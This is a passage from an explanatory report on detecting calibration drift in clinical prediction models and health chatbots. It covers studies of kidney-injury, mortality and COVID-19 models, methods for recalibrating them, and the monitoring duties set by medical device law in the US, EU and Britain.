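Here n_h is the number of graded answers, σ is the standard deviation of a single answer's error, and τ is the standard deviation of the true gaps between specialties. The auditor can estimate τ² by taking the variance of the measured gaps and subtracting the part that sampling noise would produce. Suppose that the overall gap is 6 points, τ is 4 points and a specialty's measured gap is 20 points:

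| Graded answers | Weight on the specialty's own data | Estimated gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.27 | 9.8 |
| 315 | 0.80 | 17.2 |
| 500 | 0.86 | 18.1 |

Partially pooled estimates are closer to the truth on average, but they can hide a problem in a small group. If an update made the chatbot overconfident by 20 points in one rare specialty, and only 30 answers there had been graded, partial pooling would estimate the gap at about 10 points. A measured gap of 20 points in a small specialty is a good reason to grade a few hundred more answers there, even if the pooled estimate looks unremarkable.

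## What has long-term monitoring of clinical prediction models found?

In several studies, clinical prediction models went on ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks became too high as the outcomes became rarer. A conventional risk model stays the same until someone changes it, so if its calibration worsens, the cause must lie in the patients, their care or the data. The longest records of calibration come from these models rather than from chatbots, because hospital records let researchers compare the models' predictions with patients' outcomes over many years.

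### Nine years of predicting kidney injury

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict whether a hospital patient would suddenly lose kidney function. They developed the models on admissions to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years.

All seven models maintained their discrimination but came to predict too many kidney injuries. The excess grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) and the neural network.

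If better care halves every patient's risk of kidney injury, a model built on the old data will still rank patients by risk as well as before. But it will overestimate the risk by 10 percentage points for patients with a predicted risk of 20%, and by 2.5 points for those with a predicted risk of 5%.

Davis and colleagues found that the growing overprediction was strongly linked to changes in the rate of kidney injury. The differences between the models appeared when the relation between the predictors and the outcome changed. A hospital that tracked only AUROC would have missed both problems.

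Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018), in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, used the same design to predict death within 30 days, with models built on admissions from 2006 and tested on those from 2007 to 2013. Discrimination again held steady, but only the neural network's calibration stayed stable. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis's thesis on both outcomes, reports that one regression model drifted about as little as the random forest when predicting deaths, so machine learning isn't necessarily the safer choice. That regression penalized large coefficients, which limits overfitting.

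Other records also show a decline, though they provide less information about calibration. *Performance drift in machine learning models for cardiac surgery* used data on British heart operations from 2012 to 2019 to test five machine learning models and EuroSCORE II, an established formula for the risk of death after heart surgery. The researchers developed the new models on the earliest 70% of the data and tested them on the rest. A review by Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, reports strong evidence that performance fell, alongside changes in the patients and in which variables mattered most. The review also describes models that predict death in hospital, which were tested on 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland. They remained useful for more than a year, then gradually declined.

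### A detector that follows the calibration curve

Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, developed a system to detect calibration drift as outcomes arrive. The system updates a calibration curve with each patient and automatically adjusts the length of its monitoring window.

The curve estimates the true risk q for any predicted risk p. In its simplest form, it is the familiar straight line on the log-odds scale:

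logit q = a + b × logit p

After each patient, the program compares the outcome y (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) with q and moves the curve slightly towards the result:

a ← a + η(y − q)

b ← b + η(y − q) × logit p

Here η is a small step size, so a single patient barely moves the curve. If events keep occurring less often than the curve implies, it gradually falls. With a larger η, the curve responds to changes sooner but is noisier.

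The program then measures how far each prediction lies from the curve. If a model predicts a 10% risk and the curve gives 7%, the distance is three percentage points. ADWIN, the adaptive-window method described earlier, checks whether the average distance is larger in the newer part of the window than in the older part. If the increase is too large to be due to chance, the system raises an alarm and drops the older patients from the window.

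Suppose the average distance was one point for 5,000 patients and three points for the latest 1,000. The alarm would come with a suggested window of roughly those 1,000 patients, whose data the hospital could use to recalibrate the model. In simulations, the suggested windows contained mostly patients from after the drift began. Any earlier patients in the window would make the correction slightly too small.

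The usual alternative is to update a model on a fixed schedule. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where the detector was developed, describes this as inefficient and sometimes detrimental. A simulation in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found such harm when the event rate stayed constant. Every updating method left the calibration intercept and slope further from their targets than no updating did, because the updates were fitting noise. When the event rate rose or fell, the intercept of the model without updates drifted steadily away from its target.

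### COVID-19 models that updated themselves

During the pandemic, drift that would normally take years happened in months. Levy, Coppa and colleagues (2022), in *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, used records of 34,912 patients admitted to a New York hospital group with COVID-19 between March 2020 and spring 2022. They built three models of 28-day survival and tested them on a later group of 25,677 of these patients. Survival was 77.0% among the patients used for development and initial testing, and 89.1% in the later group.

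For the main model, the AUROC fell only from 0.772 to 0.758, but the integrated calibration index (ICI) rose from 0.047 to 0.119. The ICI is the average distance between the predictions and a smoothed calibration curve, similar to ECE but without bins. The area under the precision-recall curve, another common measure, improved from 0.912 to 0.945. It tends to rise when the outcome it counts, here survival, becomes more common, so this improvement doesn't show that the predictions became more reliable.

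The self-updating version worked as follows:

1. The program calculated the ICI on a window of 2,000 patients.
2. If the ICI was above 0.03, it updated the model.
3. It moved the window forward by 500 patients and repeated the check.

With a death rate of about 11%, the standard error in 2,000 patients is about 0.7 percentage points. A three-point error in the overall level is more than four standard errors, so chance alone would seldom trigger an update. However, the long window slows detection of a sudden change, because the first 500 patients after the change make up only a quarter of the window. The program also has to wait 28 days for each outcome.

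These are the ICIs over the whole later group:

| Update method | Main model | Logistic regression | Boosted decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.116 | 0.109 |
| Intercept only | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Intercept and slope | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.016 |
| Re-estimating the model | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.015 |

Changing a single number, the intercept, removed more than 80% of the calibration error in every model. The decision trees drifted nearly as much as the regressions, so machine learning did not have the advantage here that it had in the veterans' hospitals. A flexible model may stay better calibrated when its patients change gradually, but it can't account for a vaccine or treatment introduced after it was trained.

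### When simple recalibration beats a full refit

Adjusting the intercept adds the same amount to every prediction on the log-odds scale. Adding −0.35, for example, lowers a predicted risk of 17.8% to 13.2% and one of 40% to about 32%. The ranking of patients by risk stays the same. Full recalibration also multiplies the log-odds by a new slope, which can make the predictions less extreme. Refitting the model estimates every coefficient again.

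Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared these methods on American lung transplants. They built a model of death within a year on 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died, and tested it on 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015, of whom 13.2% died. These are the results when they updated the model every quarter, using only the newest quarter's data:

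| Strategy | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept only | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |

A calibration slope of 0.02 means that differences between patients' predicted risks in the refitted model had almost no relation to differences in their actual risks. The average quarter had 456 patients and 60 deaths, or four deaths for each of the 15 parameters being estimated, so the model mostly fitted random variation in that quarter's data. One quarter was enough to estimate the overall death rate to within about three percentage points.

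With eight quarters of data in each update, the refitted model's slope improved to 0.76 and its Brier score matched the recalibrated model's. In the COVID-19 study, a window of 2,000 patients contained roughly 200 deaths, and refitting did about as well as recalibration. The choice between them therefore depends on how many events the hospital has observed, and neither study gives a good reason to refit when recalibration is enough.

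The transplant study probably overstates how quickly updating can help. Schnellinger and colleagues updated the model with the one-year outcomes of patients from one quarter and tested it on patients from the next, but in practice a hospital would not know those outcomes until about a year later. The original model was also weak, so the advantage of recalibration might be smaller for a better model.

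### What to do after an alarm

A hospital should check the data and the labels before changing the model. In *Validation is not enough*, a study of clinical AI systems after deployment, calibration worsened before discrimination did. Missing inputs, late data and changes in which variables were available often came before the loss of calibration, and were more strongly associated with it than changes in the patients were. The veterans' hospital studies point more towards changes in event rates, perhaps because researchers who analyse old records don't see the delays in a live data feed.

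A change in how a hospital measures something can also cause miscalibration. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) cite nine real examples in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*. If a laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units, recalibration might improve the average prediction but leave individual predictions badly wrong, so the right response is to repair the input.

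If the data and labels are sound, the next step is to find out what changed. Guan and colleagues distinguish changes in the patients, in how common the outcome is, and in the relation between patients' characteristics and the outcome. In *A nonparametric updating method to correct clinical prediction model drift*, Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2019) developed a test for choosing an update that suits the change. The test accounts for sample size to avoid overfitting when the sample is small. It tends to select an intercept correction when only the frequency of the outcome has changed, a refit when patients' characteristics relate differently to the outcome, and no update when nothing has changed.

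| What the investigation finds | Response |
|---|---|
| Faulty inputs, outcomes or grades | Repair them and measure calibration again |
| Predictions too high or too low overall | Adjust the intercept |
| Predictions also too extreme or too cautious | Recalibrate the intercept and slope |
| Predictors relate differently to the outcome | Retrain, if there are enough new events |
| No safe correction, or the model no longer helps | Withdraw the model |

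The order runs from the smallest change to the largest, but a hospital can protect patients before it finishes the investigation. During the first wave of COVID-19, one hospital temporarily turned off its sepsis alerts while it dealt with a change in their pattern, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). A pause like this suits a model whose errors could cause harm within days. When a model slightly overestimates a long-term risk, patients might lose more from having no prediction than from the error.

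After any correction, the hospital should test the model on patients whose data it did not use for the correction. It should also check groups of patients separately, because recalibrating on the whole population can leave a gap between groups, as it did in the study of veterans' operations.

### A good warning can look like a bad prediction

All of these corrections assume that the recorded outcomes reflect the patients' original risks. This assumption fails when doctors act on the model's predictions and change the outcomes. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of kidney injury, and the hospital warns doctors about any risk above 15%. The doctors stop drugs that can damage the kidneys, which prevents half of the injuries. Only 100 patients are injured instead of 200, so the model appears to overestimate risk by 10 percentage points.

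If the hospital recalibrates the model to these outcomes, similar patients will get a predicted risk of 10%. The doctors no longer receive a warning and no longer act:

| Period | Predicted risk | Warning | Injuries per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | Yes | 100 |
| After recalibration | 10% | No | 200 |
| After a second recalibration | 20% | Yes | 100 |

The recalibrated model looks wrong again, this time because it underestimates risk. A second recalibration restores the warnings. Each automatic update fits the model to the previous period's outcomes, and its predictions for the next period are wrong. In the middle period, 100 more patients per 1,000 are injured.

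An auditor can't tell from outcomes alone whether the warnings worked or the model really drifted. If a safer drug had halved everyone's risk, the hospital would also have seen 100 injuries, and lowering the predictions would have been right. The auditor therefore needs to know whether doctors saw each warning and what they did next. Restricting the audit to patients whose doctors ignored the warning would bias it, because doctors are more likely to ignore warnings about patients who seem well. Withholding warnings for a random group of patients would give a fair comparison, but it is hard to justify if the treatment is known to work.

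The veterans' kidney study doesn't have this problem because the researchers applied their models to old records, so the models' warnings can't have caused the fall in injuries. The problem grows once hospitals use models in care, and one model can also affect another. ACP Internist describes a simulation, based on 130,000 intensive care admissions, in which using models to predict death or kidney injury made both those models and others perform worse. For example, a warning about kidney injury might lead a doctor to give fluids, which would change the blood test results used by a model that predicts death.

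Diagnostic models can also be affected by their own use, even though treatment can't change whether a patient already had the disease. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a model called T-MACS, warns that using the model can change which patients it is used on and how their test results relate to the diagnosis. A hospital that recalibrated such a model every month would partly be fitting it to the effects of the model's earlier predictions.

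### How often does anyone monitor these models?

Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, searched for every published method of monitoring clinical AI. They screened 13,329 publications up to November 2023 and found 39 that gave enough detail. Only nine described a method tested or used in a clinic. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Six covered calibration and three covered fairness between groups of patients.

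According to the review, neither the drift detector nor the self-updating COVID-19 models had yet been tested in clinical use. Their results come from simulations and past records, so they don't show whether busy staff would respond to an alarm or how much harm a faster response would prevent.

Hospitals can monitor their models without publishing a paper about it, so the nine publications don't show how many do. Andersen and colleagues also excluded publications that didn't name a metric or statistical method, and products that people use without a health professional, which rules out most patient chatbots. The review is better evidence that hospitals can learn little from one another. It found only one official guideline on specific methods, and that guideline seemed to assume that the true outcomes were readily available.

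Some well-known models have gone years between updates. Jenkins and colleagues note that EuroSCORE II appeared 13 years after the original, although QRISK, a British model of heart attack and stroke risk, is updated yearly. Schnellinger and colleagues report that the score used to allocate donor lungs in the United States was updated only twice in the decade after it was introduced in 2005.

A model can be out of date when it is first used. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if an outcome's frequency changes steadily over five years of data, the model will be calibrated to the middle of that period. If the outcome becomes one percentage point rarer each year, predictions will already be about 2.5 points too high when data collection ends.

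### What carries over to language models

The clearest lesson for chatbots is to measure calibration directly, since years of stable ranking did not keep the kidney models calibrated. The transplant results also favour simple corrections when few answers have been graded. A sample of 500 graded answers is enough to correct a large error in the overall level of confidence, but too small to fit a separate correction for every specialty.

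Those 500 grades are much harder to get than 500 hospital outcomes, which Levy and colleagues' program could read from patients' records. But expert grading largely avoids the feedback problem. An expert who compares an answer with current evidence can mark a warning as justified even if the patient followed it and stayed well.

The speed of the drift will probably differ too. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) argues that existing monitoring assumes a model will deteriorate as its patients become less like its training data, which fits language models poorly. A language model has no single training population or task, and its supplier may replace it overnight. Nine years of gradual drift in a fixed formula therefore give little guidance on how often to test a chatbot, though it needs testing after every known update.

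The paper proposes monitoring the capabilities that a model uses in many tasks, instead of each task alone. For example, a hospital might use the same model to summarise clinic notes, discharge letters and research papers. If an update made all the summaries sound too certain, pooling them would give the hospital a larger sample and an earlier warning. The hospital would still need separate checks for tasks where an error is dangerous.

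A change between repeat tests is also harder to interpret for a language model than for a risk model. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of those changes could be random variation between runs, and some could be corrections. A fixed regression formula would have returned the same risk for the same patient both times.

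The biggest difference is in the available repairs. An operator that shows users a percentage can recalibrate it without access to the model. But most chatbots express confidence in words, and a sentence such as "this is a migraine" contains no number to recalibrate. The operator can tell the model to hedge when unsure, but that may not work, as Tao and colleagues found with GPT-5.

Retraining is usually up to the supplier. An operator that can't correct the model can ask for the previous version, give the model better reference material, send questions on some topics to a clinician or turn the feature off. The operator should agree with the supplier in advance which of these will be possible, because an alarm is of little use if the operator can't act on it.

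## What must makers and hospitals monitor by law?

Medical device law in the United States, the European Union and Britain does not specifically require anyone to measure whether a health AI is overconfident. Makers must report serious harm, and in Europe they must also report unusual rises in lesser incidents. Slight overconfidence on average would rarely trigger either duty. These rules usually don't cover a general chatbot that its maker doesn't sell for a medical purpose.

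### American duties start with harm or a design change

Under US reporting rules (21 CFR Part 803), makers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and about malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Hospitals must report such deaths to the FDA and the maker, and such injuries to the maker. Each report concerns one event, so these rules don't require anyone to look for a pattern across thousands of answers.

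Quality rules don't fill the gap. They require makers to verify a device again after changing its design, but *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the performance of generative AI may drift without any discrete change. The FDA can add duties for a new type of device through "special controls". When its advisers discussed monitoring plans for generative AI in November 2024, they suggested periodic reviews of chat transcripts and a central database of errors, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

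Advocates of stricter monitoring say that 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools have a plan for surveillance after release. The figure appears to come from *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale et al., 2024), which examined the FDA's public summaries of 692 devices and found a prospective study for post-market surveillance in 9.0% of them. A maker can have a plan without running a study, or leave the plan out of the public summary, so the share of tools with some kind of plan is probably higher, but nobody can check plans that makers don't publish.

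### What the FDA has asked since 2025

On 30 September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) covered drift in some detail, including how makers and hospitals detect changes in a device's inputs and outputs, what triggers a closer look, and how they define and respond to a decline in performance. The agency was most interested in methods already in use at scale. None of its questions mentioned calibration, and it stated that the request set no policy or expectations.

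The main follow-up, the FDA's discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, appeared on 18 August 2026 and does address calibration. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, describes ten abilities that makers might have to test before release. One covers calibration, uncertainty and knowing when to defer to a clinician. False confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an answer that steers the patient towards a particular action would not make the FDA treat it as less directive.

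The agency is also considering three kinds of monitoring after release: repeating the tests periodically, having clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for drift. If it required repeated calibration tests, American regulation would address overconfidence directly for the first time. But the repeated tests would work like a probe set and could miss overconfidence that appears only on new kinds of questions. Clinicians could catch it in their review if they recorded both how confident each answer sounded and whether it was right.

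These proposals are tentative, since the paper is not even draft guidance and the FDA left open whether it has the legal authority to carry them out. Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may need new powers. The agency has also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, which Lenz says it has been reluctant to do in her experience. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the head of the FDA's digital health centre is aiming for formal guidance. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, warns that this could take months or years. The agency published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance followed several years later.

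The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices and is paying for better data on how such devices perform. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical devices, announced a contract to build a surveillance system using 12 months of performance data from American hospitals. The results will go on a public dashboard. ECRI still has to define the performance measures, which could include calibration. Participation is voluntary, and hospitals will be able to join until March 2027.

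### European trend reporting

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (Regulation 2017/745) comes closer to a statistical test. Under Article 87, makers report serious incidents one by one. Article 88 deals with incidents that aren't serious and with expected side effects, which makers have to track as a group:

1. The maker states in its technical documentation how often such incidents are foreseeable.
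2. In its surveillance plan, the maker sets an observation period and a method for deciding whether a rise is statistically significant.
3. The maker compares the incidents it records with the foreseeable level.
4. If frequency or severity has risen significantly, and the rise could substantially change the balance of benefit and risk and expose people to unacceptable risks, the maker reports the trend to the authorities.

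If a maker promised a certain level of calibration, it might have to treat a clear fall below that level as an incident, because Article 2 defines the term to include any "deterioration in the characteristics or performance of a device". Annex III also requires the surveillance plan to contain suitable indicators and thresholds for reassessing benefit and risk, and the overconfidence gap would be a good indicator. But the Regulation doesn't mention calibration, and a maker that never measured it would have no deterioration to record.

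EU device law mostly relies on voluntary reporting from hospitals. Member states must encourage health professionals and patients to report incidents, and some national laws make reporting mandatory.

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) will add a duty to monitor AI systems even when no incident has occurred. Under Article 72, makers of high-risk systems must actively collect and analyse data on their performance throughout their life. Article 26 requires hospitals and other organisations that use these systems to monitor them according to the maker's instructions. Most diagnostic software will count as high-risk, because device law already requires an independent body to assess it.

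These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices. Even then, the Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and does not mention calibration, so a maker could track accuracy alone.

Great Britain's rules differ little in substance, though it has had its own version of trend reporting since June 2025 and the AI Act does not apply there. An expert group hosted by the British regulator proposes judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026, *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*). To detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, the group suggests measures such as accuracy,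 sensitivity and AUC, but it lists no measure of calibration.

### Why a rise in incidents is a poor substitute for a gap

Counting incidents can work well when a system gives very many answers. In the earlier example of a chatbot that states 85% confidence, a fall in accuracy from 85% to 80% raised the count from 15 to 20 reports per 10,000 answers. A one-sided test at the 5% level would have an 80% chance of detecting that rise after about 41,000 answers, which the largest chatbots give in well under an hour. An auditor who graded the answers would need only about 340, but an expert would have to spend time on each one.

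The calculation assumes that users always report the same share of errors, which is unlikely. If that share rose from 1% to 1.33%, the number of reports would rise by a third with no change in the chatbot. If the chatbot began to sound surer and users reported only 0.75% of its errors, the number of reports would stay at 15 even though accuracy had fallen to 80%.

A more basic problem is that Article 88 compares incidents with the level the maker had foreseen. If a chatbot was five points overconfident at release and its maker had forecast the resulting 20 reports per 10,000 answers, it could stay that overconfident for years without producing a reportable trend.

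Incident counts also omit errors that nobody noticed. ECRI (2026) said that American healthcare had no central mechanism for tracking how often AI tools are wrong. In its survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, 31% had seen an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. The survey was small, and ECRI was promoting its own reporting service. But if a third of such people can't tell whether they have seen an error, the number of reports is a poor measure of how many errors occur.

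### Chatbots that nobody sells as medical devices

Whether device law covers a product depends mainly on what its maker intends it for, as shown by the maker's claims and marketing, and much less on how people use it. In the EU, general-purpose software is not a medical device even when people use it in healthcare settings (recital 19 of the Medical Device Regulation). The FDA likewise regulates devices rather than generative AI as such. A general chatbot can therefore answer millions of questions about symptoms without its maker having any duty under device law to monitor the answers.

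The boundary is less clear when a company adds health features. Covington notes that the FDA's discussion paper doesn't settle which functions are devices, and that some or all of those now in use may fall outside the agency's focus. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom added generative AI to its over-the-counter glucose sensors in 2024 to give personalised wellness recommendations. The company said it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA before release.

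American law also excludes some software that supports clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. That exclusion does not cover software for patients, so an app sold to diagnose patients at home would normally be a device.

Device law can cover one product built on a language model and not another. A company that builds a diagnostic app on a general model has to show that the finished app is safe and effective. A general chatbot built on the same model may give the same answer with the same confidence and need no such evidence. The AI Act requires makers of the most capable general models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, but those duties were not designed to find a five-point gap between confidence and accuracy in answers about drug doses. A hospital that lets its staff use a general chatbot therefore can't rely on device law to make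 the supplier monitor it.

### Should calibration monitoring be compulsory?

The FDA's 2025 request drew more than 100 comments, which MedTech Dive summarised:

| Who commented | Position |
|---|---|
| AdvaMed, a device industry group | Use existing quality rules; no duplicate or prescriptive requirements |
| Medical Device Manufacturers Association | Special monitoring only in special circumstances; perhaps none for models that don't change themselves |
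| American Hospital Association | Duties for makers, scaled to risk, with a focus on diagnosis and treatment |
| American College of Surgeons | Monitoring by vendors, not clinicians |
| The Light Collective, a patients' group | Measures that include extra visits, confusion and distress |

The American Medical Informatics Association also supported continuous monitoring and called for hospitals to share data so that results could be pooled (AMIA's *Washington Download*, 2025).

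None of these positions singles out calibration. The argument for requiring makers to monitor it is that the other duties can miss overconfidence. Incident reports rarely reveal a small gap between confidence and accuracy, and accuracy figures don't change when only confidence does. Voluntary monitoring also puts honest makers at a disadvantage, because competitors can avoid having overconfidence to disclose by never measuring it.

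A model's performance can worsen even if the model never changes, so the manufacturers' association has a weak case for suggesting that unchanging models may not need monitoring. The kidney injury models in the veterans' hospitals never changed, but they came to overestimate risk as injuries became rarer. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a breast-screening AI that also stayed the same, but the share of women recalled for further tests tripled after a software update altered the images from the mammography machine.

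The burden of monitoring is a more serious objection. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's response to the 2026 paper, warned that rules that are too strict or too loose could delay access to useful tools and discourage investment. The hospital association added that rural hospitals may lack the staff to monitor AI at all. If two experts each spent five minutes on each of 500 answers, one audit would take about 83 hours. If 1,000 hospitals each ran one, the audits would take about 83,000 hours, mostly spent checking the same few products.

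That is a reason to make the supplier responsible for most of the grading. But a supplier's average over all its customers could hide a problem at one hospital with unusual patients, so hospitals would still have to supply samples. Innolitics, by contrast, argues that monitoring after release would save companies money if the FDA accepted smaller studies beforehand. The firm has a commercial interest in that arrangement, and the saving would disappear if the FDA required monitoring as well as full-size studies.

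Privacy limits monitoring because somebody has to read the conversations. The FDA asked commenters how they protect patients' data, and its advisers' idea of reviewing chat transcripts would expose much of that data. The law doesn't forbid such reviews outright. US health privacy rules let hospitals use records to assess the quality of care without each patient's authorisation. EU data protection law allows the use of health data to ensure that medical devices are safe if a law provides for that use with suitable safeguards, so a law that requires monitoring could also permit it.

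A badly written monitoring rule could easily cause alarm fatigue, in which staff stop responding because most alarms are false, though MedTech Dive's summary does not list this among the objections. Suppose a hospital had to test each of 50 AI tools every month in 20 specialties at the 5% level. It would get about 600 false alarms a year even if every tool were perfectly calibrated. With one CUSUM per tool, 500 graded answers per tool each week and an average of one false alarm per 100,000 answers, it would get about 13 a year. A legal duty to monitor calibration would therefore need to limit false alarms as well as set how often tools are tested.
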